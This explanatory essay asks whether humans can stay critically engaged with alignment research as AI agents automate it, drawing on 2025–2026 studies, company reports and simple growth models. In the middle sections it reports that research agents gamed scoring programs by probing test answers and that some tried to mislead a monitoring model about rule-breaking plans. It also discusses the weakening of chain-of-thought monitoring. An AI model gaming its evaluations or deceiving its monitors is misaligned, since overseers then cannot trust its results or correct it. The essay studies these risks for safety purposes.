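# Can human researchers keep understanding alignment research as AI speeds it up?

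## The question and the two usual answers

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. Researchers try out training methods, test models for deception and other bad behaviour, and study what goes on inside the trained networks. People used to do nearly all of this themselves, but AI systems are taking over a growing share. In automated alignment research, AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and interpret results.

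A developer needs reasons to believe that a safety technique works, but people may not be able to keep up if AI speeds up research and new techniques arrive by the hundred. One usual answer is to slow the research to a pace that people can follow. The other is to make new work so easy to understand that people can follow it at full speed.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The worry rests on an idea from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The novelist Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *Vernor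 Vinge on the Singularity*. In the quoted passage, Good does not explain how people would check what the machine told them.

The present-day version of the loop does not need a machine that beats people at everything. It goes like this:

1. A developer trains an AI system that can do part of an AI researcher's job, such as coding and running experiments.
2. The developer runs many copies of it, and they find better ways to train AI systems.
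3. With those methods the developer trains a stronger system, even on the same hardware.
4. The stronger system does a larger part of the research, and the cycle starts again with less human work in it.

In ordinary research, progress takes more and more human effort as the problems get harder. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a way around this, because developers use the research process to make itself more efficient as well as its products. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this works so well that years of progress happen in months or less.

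Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, writes down the simplest model. Let C be the capability of AI systems at AI research, and let it improve in proportion to its own level:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

Capability then doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time, so growth is exponential and may be fast or slow depending on k. The doubling time would shrink only if each gain raised the rate of improvement more than proportionally. Lermen also acknowledges that the model ignores slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns to ideas. The loop can therefore exist without an explosion, and how much it hinders human understanding depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

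### What people could be doing

"Keeping humans in the loop" can mean different jobs. Suppose an AI research agent reports a training method that halves how often a model lies on a standard test. A manager can read the summary and the test result and approve the method for the next model without knowing why it works. An engineer can also monitor the agent's behaviour without this knowledge, by checking that the agent used only its assigned computing power and that its written reasoning contains nothing alarming.

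Critical engagement requires more, because a researcher must understand a technique well enough to find its faults and reject it. Here, someone would have to suspect that the model has learned to recognise the test and still lies everywhere else, and then design an experiment to check whether it has done that or has actually stopped lying.

The difference matters for policy. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. After a workshop with 20 participants, they proposed a stricter standard. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research, its people should "fully understand" the safety-critical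 details of how the company trains and tests its AI systems and establishes that they are safe. They defined that point as when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They separately recommended monitoring tools that catch agents misusing computing power.

Monitoring is not a safe fallback either. OpenAI's main approach has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that the company is progressively less able to rely on this. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, so he is making this admission against his own interest. One cause he gives is that newer models have become much smarter even without written reasoning.

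### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the case for the two answers looks like this:

1. People must stay critically engaged with alignment research. For each technique on which safety depends, somebody must understand it well enough to find its faults and reject it.
2. As AI systems take over AI research, they will produce such techniques faster than people can understand them unaided.
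3. If techniques arrive faster than people can understand them, people can stay critically engaged only if the techniques arrive more slowly or each one takes less effort to understand.
4. Therefore either the research must slow down or understanding must be easy to maintain.

The third step is close to arithmetic. If research yields R safety-relevant techniques a month, understanding each one takes h expert hours, and H expert hours are available each month, people keep up as long as R × h ≤ H. Hiring raises H, but experts take years to train. Slowing research lowers R, while better explanations and AI assistance lower h. These last two approaches can be combined. If R grows tenfold and better tools cut h to a fifth, halving the pace of research would restore the balance.

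R depends on how much of the research counts as "safety-relevant". If only a small part does, people can ignore the rest, and R is smaller than it looks. Somebody still has to sort the research, and if an AI system does it, people depend on a judgement they have not checked.

The second step is a forecast, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, supports with growth rates. The cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the "population" of automated researchers grow 25-fold a year once it matched the human one, compared with growth of under 5% a year in total research effort today. People do not speed up in the same way, and the essay compares their situation to a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone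 is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The forecast extrapolates from trends in early 2025, and more AI labour does not produce sound results at a fixed rate. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also reports that automated researchers already produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, so h can rise along with R.

Some researchers reject the first step. Aircraft passengers don't check the stress calculations for the wing; they rely on the people and procedures behind it. Similarly, people might hand alignment research to AI systems without understanding it, provided they had strong evidence that the systems were trustworthy. Even Clymer and colleagues allow for this, saying that developers should not let AI systems assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling justification for trusting them. This would be a third answer, making the other two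 unnecessary for the work handed over. But the evidence of trustworthiness is itself a product of alignment research, and somebody has to judge it, so people would have to stay critically engaged at least until the handover.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

OpenAI made the first large attempt to automate alignment research. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run in vast numbers to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The plan started from a version of the second step above: existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

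The team planned to use AI assistance to supervise tasks that people find hard to judge, search automatically for problematic behaviour and internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. According to a footnote, success would still require evidence and arguments that convinced human experts in the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

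In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that with millions of virtual researchers at work, people could not look at everything and give detailed feedback, and would miss important bugs. He wanted people to stay in the loop even when they were long past understanding all of the research, with somebody at least trying to follow the high-level picture. People would then oversee the research without engaging critically with most of the techniques. Leike was hopeful because he thought evaluating alignment research is fundamentally easier than doing it, much as recognising a good paper is easier than writing one.

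He also wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the same staff could then support a hundred or a thousand times as much research. But if critical engagement takes up a tenth of the work and nobody can automate it or make it faster, output can grow at most tenfold, however good the AI systems become. A developer that wants the thousandfold gain therefore has to shrink the human share of the work, which puts pressure on human understanding.

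Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had contributed to the announcement, was blunter in 2024. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that people would have "no hope of following along" and compared them to first graders supervising people with several doctorates. If he is right, h is infinite for some techniques, because no number of hours would be enough to understand them. Slowing down would then help only if the extra time went into finding safety methods that people can understand, or into making people better at understanding them.

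### Carlsmith's two loops

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, described a model with a single developer and two quantities that leads to nearly the same choice. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI system the developer has built. The safety range is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The developer must keep the frontier below the safety range all the way up to superintelligence.

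Each quantity has a feedback loop. In the capability loop, stronger AI systems speed up the research that makes AI systems stronger. In the safety loop, those systems speed up alignment research and can help people estimate risks and coordinate. At every stage, the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

Without AI labour in the safety loop, a small number of slow people must extend the safety range while many fast AI systems push the frontier up. The developer must then restrain the frontier heavily, or it will build something it cannot make safe. Carlsmith allows one exception, that alignment might prove so easy that a little human labour is enough, but he does not want to rely on it.

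This dilemma is about who does the work, whereas the numbered argument is about who understands it. A developer who puts AI systems into the safety loop escapes the dilemma but then faces the problem of understanding their work. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of evaluating alignment research as a central obstacle to automating it. His near-term target is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the top human experts, which does not require people to stop checking its work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", but adds that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have.

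Will the safety loop keep up if both loops get AI labour? In 2023 Leike thought that if automation helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more because its research community was much smaller. Lermen denies that automation will help both equally. Capabilities research has scores that an automated researcher can push up, and a model cannot easily fake a correct proof or working code. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and harder to score. Lermen's argument is stronger, at least for the parts of alignment that lack a clear test.

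### Why the question is live in 2026

The leading laboratories now discuss the dilemma as part of their current planning. Pachocki gave the sharpest statement of it in September 2026. He names two main options and wants both: strengthening alignment and monitoring alongside the AI while finding ways to keep people in the loop, and coordinating to slow development as needed. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI still directs its research towards self-improving AI, which he considers the only way to stay at the frontier.

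Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, in a report that also gave figures for how much of its own code AI now writes. The company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In the most severe of its three scenarios, the pace depends almost entirely on available computing power, and people move into oversight and verification (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*). The accompanying fear is that misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*). Both companies benefit commercially if people believe their products are about to become this powerful,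 which is a reason to trust their forecasts somewhat less.

Researchers have less reason to promote their work when they speak anonymously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 17 of the transcripts, the interviewers found a fear of "adaptation lag", in which AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control it. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck and companies to try to remove them "by all means".

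The sample leans towards people who already cared about the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found seven participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten more through personal networks and referrals, so the 20 out of 25 figure does not estimate opinion across the field. The disagreements may be more informative. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 transcripts, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

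## What human researchers still contribute

Since Field and colleagues held their interviews in 2025, several groups have given AI agents real research problems and compared the agents' work with people's. The agents beat experienced researchers in some comparisons and failed badly in others, depending largely on which part of the research they had to do.

The table divides alignment research into six steps, using the earlier example of a method for making a model lie less.

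| Step | Example | Who does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Work on lying before flattery | People |
| Defining the measure | Build a test of how often a model lies | People |
| Proposing ideas | Suggest training the model on its own honest answers | AI agents where a test can score the idea, mostly people elsewhere |
| Running experiments | Write the code and train the model | AI agents, with people stepping in on longer tasks |
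| Interpreting results | Decide whether the model is honest or has learned to spot the test | AI agents write the first analysis, people decide which results to trust |
| Combining evidence | Judge from all the tests whether the next model is safe to use | People |

Researchers go round these steps many times, and a strange result can send them back to change the measure or drop the problem.

### Agents against people on a scored problem

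In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on an open alignment problem. The agents got far better results than two of the authors had achieved by hand. Jan Leike, one of the authors, had helped lead OpenAI's attempt to build an automated alignment researcher.

The problem was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It simulates a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than they are. In the main version, a small model judged which of two chat replies was better, and was often wrong. A model about eight times its size learned from those judgements. The researcher's job was to find a training method that made the larger model outperform the small one.

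Wen and colleagues scored each method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the student trained with the method, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct answers. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

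The comparison somewhat favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people worked about 112 hours combined, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers to the scoring program an unlimited number of times, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice set.

Some agents used this freedom to cheat. They changed the answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and saw from the score whether the new answer was right. On a version of the task with programming problems, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the authors patched the scoring.

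Results on new data therefore count for more than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The team doesn't regard this result as a fundamental limit. They suspect they drew out the larger model's own preferences poorly, since they tried only one way of doing so.

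Human researchers chose the problem, built the datasets and fixed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. These agents improved faster and ended with higher scores than agents without directions, which converged on a few approaches. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, treats setting the direction as the only meaningful human contribution. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has no obvious reason to play down the company's agents, but he understates what its researchers contributed. Without the scoring program, the agents would have had nothing to improve, and if nobody had looked for tricks, the 0.97 would mean much less. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing the tests.

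### Ten known failures

In August 2026 a second study moved from a stand-in problem to faults that real models have. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten of them:

- sycophancy, or caving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests that a user has disguised (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
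- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of the goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure the procedure went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method. A monitoring model read the code and blocked forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying the answers of a stronger model.
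3. Each agent trained a small open model with its method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly dropped.
5. The agents read each other's results on a leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test, much like PGR, is the fraction of the gap the method closes between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that fixed two kinds of deception and left a third untouched would score zero overall.

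The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case their best method also beat the original model on a test they had not seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods did better in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool that tests a model with conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen's team then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

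But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. A researcher who could run 150 experiments would probably do better too, but hardly anyone would pay for that when a person costs $150 an hour and an agent about $4.

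More surprisingly, agents that began from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. The team launched 30 runs of each kind. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that assigning directions helped. The newer agents ran on a stronger model, and they also started from a survey of existing research, which may have given them the variety of approaches that the earlier agents lacked.

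That survey is itself a human contribution. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on an approach that human researchers published in 2023. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but they tried this only once. The experiment shows that adding one more human idea to a survey of human-written papers helped little. As Chen and colleagues say, it does not test whether human ideas help at all.

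They also tried the method on a model near the frontier, where Wen and colleagues' technique had made no clear difference. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself this time, so the audit was no longer an independent check, and it covered only the ten failures.

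### What a fixed test leaves to people

Both studies used problems on which a program could score every attempt. This made the studies possible to run, but it also means people had done much of the intellectual work before the agents started.

When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. The methods that did carry over came from optimising several benchmarks that people had selected and validated, with different sources and framings. The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes the benchmark as an objective judge that replaces a fallible human one. The paper describes it only as "pre-specified", which is more accurate because fallible people specified it.

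Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. Monitoring caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing model about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts led to a method that the study reports. Monitoring may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

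Some failures have no test yet. A new kind of misbehaviour may appear only in a more capable model, or may be so rare in today's models that nobody thought it worth measuring. The agents have nothing to improve until someone notices the problem and works out how to measure it. Other failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, which rules out trying 150 methods in a weekend.

Some of the most important alignment problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not say, may be impossible to score reliably. Chen and colleagues exclude such tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their results support handing over the middle of the research process to AI when people have defined the measure well. They provide very little evidence about alignment problems that nobody can yet measure.

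### The same model without a fixed test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated an agent without a fixed test. They chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, and gave the agent each paper's central question without the answer. The original authors then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

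Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The authors rejected both papers without hesitation, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well but had trouble deciding what a result meant and what to do about it. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software around them. The graders also saw similarities between the agents' first hypotheses and their own early attempts.

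In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

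The agents did receive criticism from reviewing software and from a separate AI reviewer, which refused to accept their drafts in any of 15 rounds. These reviews listed many of the faults that the human graders later found, including the hand-picked data. But they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. The AI reviews did at least part of the fault-finding that critical engagement requires, but the agents didn't reject their own work in response. Because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or would have rejected any paper.

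The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat 28 experienced researchers in Chen and colleagues' study. The surrounding software differed, but the missing test more likely explains why the model did worse this time. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and had co-authored the evaluation. Still, the result was uncertain beforehand. Before the experiments, 12 of the collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The finding could soon be out of date, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

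It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters to progress. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* argues that most advances in AI are incremental: developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, agents could speed up capabilities research a great deal without answering open questions well. Alignment research would gain less if Lermen is right that its goals are harder to score.

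### Choosing the next step

The Anthropic report also tests a smaller kind of judgement, deciding what to do next in the middle of an investigation. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various models then proposed a next step based on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

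Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic says it selected moments when the person was about to go wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

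Suppose that both figures held for the same model. It would then make the better choice more than half the time only if a person was about to take a detour in over two thirds of all research decisions. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers. The model could still be useful as a second opinion, but someone would still need the judgement to know when to follow its advice.

### What the companies report about their own work

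Experiments like these use a few chosen problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to measure how much of their daily research their agents do.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an AI system to which people can assign clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures are least informative about the research that is hardest to evaluate.

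OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. This is weaker evidence than it appears that people still do the planning, because the company measured how much text the agents produced, and deciding to abandon a project takes far less text than writing its code. But the company also says that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

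Anthropic's broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, rates the company's AI research and development on a six-level scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously.

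When Claude "leads" a task, a person still writes the prompt and supervises the work. The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the share for alignment research alone could be higher or lower.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is so steep that some of it is probably real, but the exact figure is less reliable. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

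An earlier review also gives reason for caution about the new ratings. METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That report had relied on a staff survey about how people used the company's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Work records avoid some of the problems of a survey, but nobody outside the company has yet shown that the new ratings are accurate.

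Anthropic also reported in June that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks. The company's example of such a task is finding out why training jobs kept crashing. The agent can tell whether the crashes have stopped, which may explain the apparent conflict between this success rate and the two rejected papers.

### How firm the evidence is

The evidence that agents can run experiments is strong because it comes from critics as well as from the companies selling the agents. The evidence that agents can propose good ideas for a scored problem is nearly as strong, although both main studies come from Anthropic and neither gave people an equal chance to iterate.

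Interpretation still seems to depend on people, but the best independent evidence for this is two rejected papers. It would be a mistake to rely on this in a long-term plan. Models are getting better at choosing the next step, and Anthropic suggests that AI systems may learn research judgement as they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a time.

So far, people have chosen the problems, defined the measures and combined the evidence, but that doesn't show that AI systems can't. Wen, Chen, Kirgis and their colleagues all gave their agents a question to start from, and none of them asked an agent to weigh all the evidence about a new model and estimate whether it was safe to use. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave too much weight to the most lenient of their reviewers, which is some reason to doubt that agents would weigh such evidence well. OpenAI nevertheless intends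 to hand over part of the work of choosing problems. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that the company wants by March 2028 would set its own research questions.

For now, the steps that people still do themselves mostly involve judgement, and they are the steps people need to do to engage critically with the research. Adding agents creates more of this work, because someone must interpret the result of every extra experiment.

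## How fast research outruns human reading

In June 2026 Lermen estimated how much text automated researchers would write and how much of it people could read. The estimate roughly indicates how much extra work agents create for people, but not how much of that text anybody needs to read.

### Ten thousand agents and a thousand readers

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The calculation has four steps:

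1. One agent produces about 1,000 tokens a second while it reasons.
2. So 10,000 agents produce 10 million tokens a second, or about 10^12 (a trillion) a day.
3. A person reads about 250 words a minute. If 1,000 people do nothing but read for 40 hours a week, they get through 600 million words a week, or roughly 10^8 (100 million) a day.
4. If a token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

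Lermen then keeps the number of readers at 1,000 and lets the number of agents grow with the world's AI computing capacity, which doubles about every seven months. Capacity doubles almost seven times in four years, so the agents' output grows about 116-fold. The gap widens from about 10^4 in September 2026 to about 10^6 in September 2030.

Some of the inputs are weakly supported. The figure of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a May 2025 blog post in which the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that it had exceeded that speed for a single user, running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A manufacturer's demonstration is a poor guide to how fast a frontier model works all day. Lermen also cites Wen and colleagues for thousands of alignment agents running in parallel, but the experiment they reported used nine.

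The conclusion holds despite these problems. Nine agents at 1,000 tokens a second would still write about nine times as much as the thousand people could read. At 100 tokens a second, they would write about as much as the people could read. The reading speed of 250 words a minute is also generous, since people read about a new training method more slowly than they read a novel.

Output is also rising outside AI labs. Anthropic reports that GitHub, the platform where people build most of the world's software, received roughly one billion code changes in all of 2025 but was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

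### How much of it anyone needs to read

Nobody reads everything human researchers think, either. Most of the trillion tokens would be reasoning on the way to a result, including dead ends and repairs to broken code. Chen and colleagues' study included 1,601 attempts, but someone who wanted to use the outcome would have to understand only the best method for each of the ten failures.

People can judge some work by its effects without reading it. Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. People can tell from the error rate whether the fixes worked, but not whether they broke something else.

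Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agents write one 10,000-word report for every 100 million tokens of work. They would then produce 10,000 reports a day, or 100 million words. Lermen's thousand readers can read exactly that much in a day, so the 10,000-fold gap would disappear.

But understanding a report well enough to find its faults takes longer than reading it. If it takes one researcher a full working week, the thousand researchers can handle 1,000 reports a week, while the agents write 70,000. People would keep up only if no more than one report in 70 mattered for safety. After four years of growth at Lermen's rate, the limit would be about one in 8,000.

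The volume of text matters more for monitoring than for critical engagement. Wen and colleagues' agents cheated in ways that a report on their best method might not have mentioned. To catch such cheating, someone has to look at the work itself, and people can't read a trillion tokens a day. Lermen discusses automated summaries and a proposal from Google DeepMind in which cheap monitoring models pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. To leave an amount that a thousand people could read, such a system would have to shrink the text about 10,000-fold. It would also have to be reliable and aligned, and Lermen objects that building such an overseer is one of the problems alignment research has yet to solve.

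### What understanding costs in speed

A simple model, using only illustrative numbers, gives an idea of how much speed a developer loses if it insists that people understand the work.

Let h be the share of the original time behind each advance that goes into human understanding. (Earlier, h was a number of hours.) AI makes the rest of the work a times as fast, and better explanations make the understanding k times as fast. Then:

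Total speed-up = 1 / (h/k + (1 − h)/a)

Suppose an advance used to take 100 days of work, ten of them spent on understanding. If AI does the other 90 days' work fifty times as fast, that part takes 1.8 days. The understanding still takes ten days, so the total is 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times as fast as before. Understanding now takes 85% of the time, up from 10%.

| Case | h | k | a | Total speed-up |
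|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 8.5 |
| AI works twice as fast again | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| People understand twice as fast | 0.1 | 2 | 50 | 15 |
| People understand five times as fast | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 26 |
| People do a fifth of the understanding | 0.02 | 1 | 50 | 25 |

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. In the starting case, doubling the speed of the AI hardly helps, while doubling the speed of understanding nearly doubles the overall speed.

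A developer could accept the 8.5-fold speedup. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but it would give up most of what the AI could deliver, and a rival that didn't wait for its people to understand the work would be nearly six times as fast. The developer could instead look for ways to help people understand the work faster, which is a research problem of its own. Or it could have people understand less and let AI systems do the rest of the checking.

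The last two rows of the table are almost equal in speed but very different for safety. With k at 5, people still understand everything and can reject a faulty technique. With h at 0.02, safety depends on what they stopped looking at. Dropping work that has no bearing on safety does little harm, but skimming the work that does matter saves just as much time and ends critical engagement. Skimming is also the easiest change to make, because nobody has to invent anything to do it.

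The model is crude. It assumes that people finish understanding one advance before work on the next begins. If they study one advance while agents work on the next, the total in the starting case rises from 8.5 to at most 10. But researchers learn a lot about a method by building it, and they lose this when an agent builds it instead. If an agent's work takes twice as long to understand as their own did, k is 0.5 and the total falls to 4.6.

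### From eight times the code to twice the progress

No published measurement shows a speed-up close to fiftyfold for AI research as a whole. Estimates for Anthropic, the company with the most public data, range from less than twofold to twelvefold, mainly because they measure different things.

Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

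Asking people gives a lower figure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The company thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for leaving it publicly unclear what the figure meant and how far the company believed it.

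There is good reason to discount such answers. In a note on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) says surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, though it is hard to tell by how much they overestimate. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. However, those developers had less practice with AI and worse tools than Anthropic's staff.

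Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code means for research. He gives the result as his own opinion and says that some colleagues disagree. He uses a standard production function from economics, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code, q_n, and the amount of everything else a researcher does, q_o:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which he puts at half. If code output grows eightfold and nothing else changes, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

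Kwa then corrects for some likely distortions. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that important experiments depend on, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as METR's early trial very roughly suggested, the estimate falls to about 2. People may also be writing code of little use. Kwa has seen colleagues build a program that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have written by hand. He settles on about 2.5.

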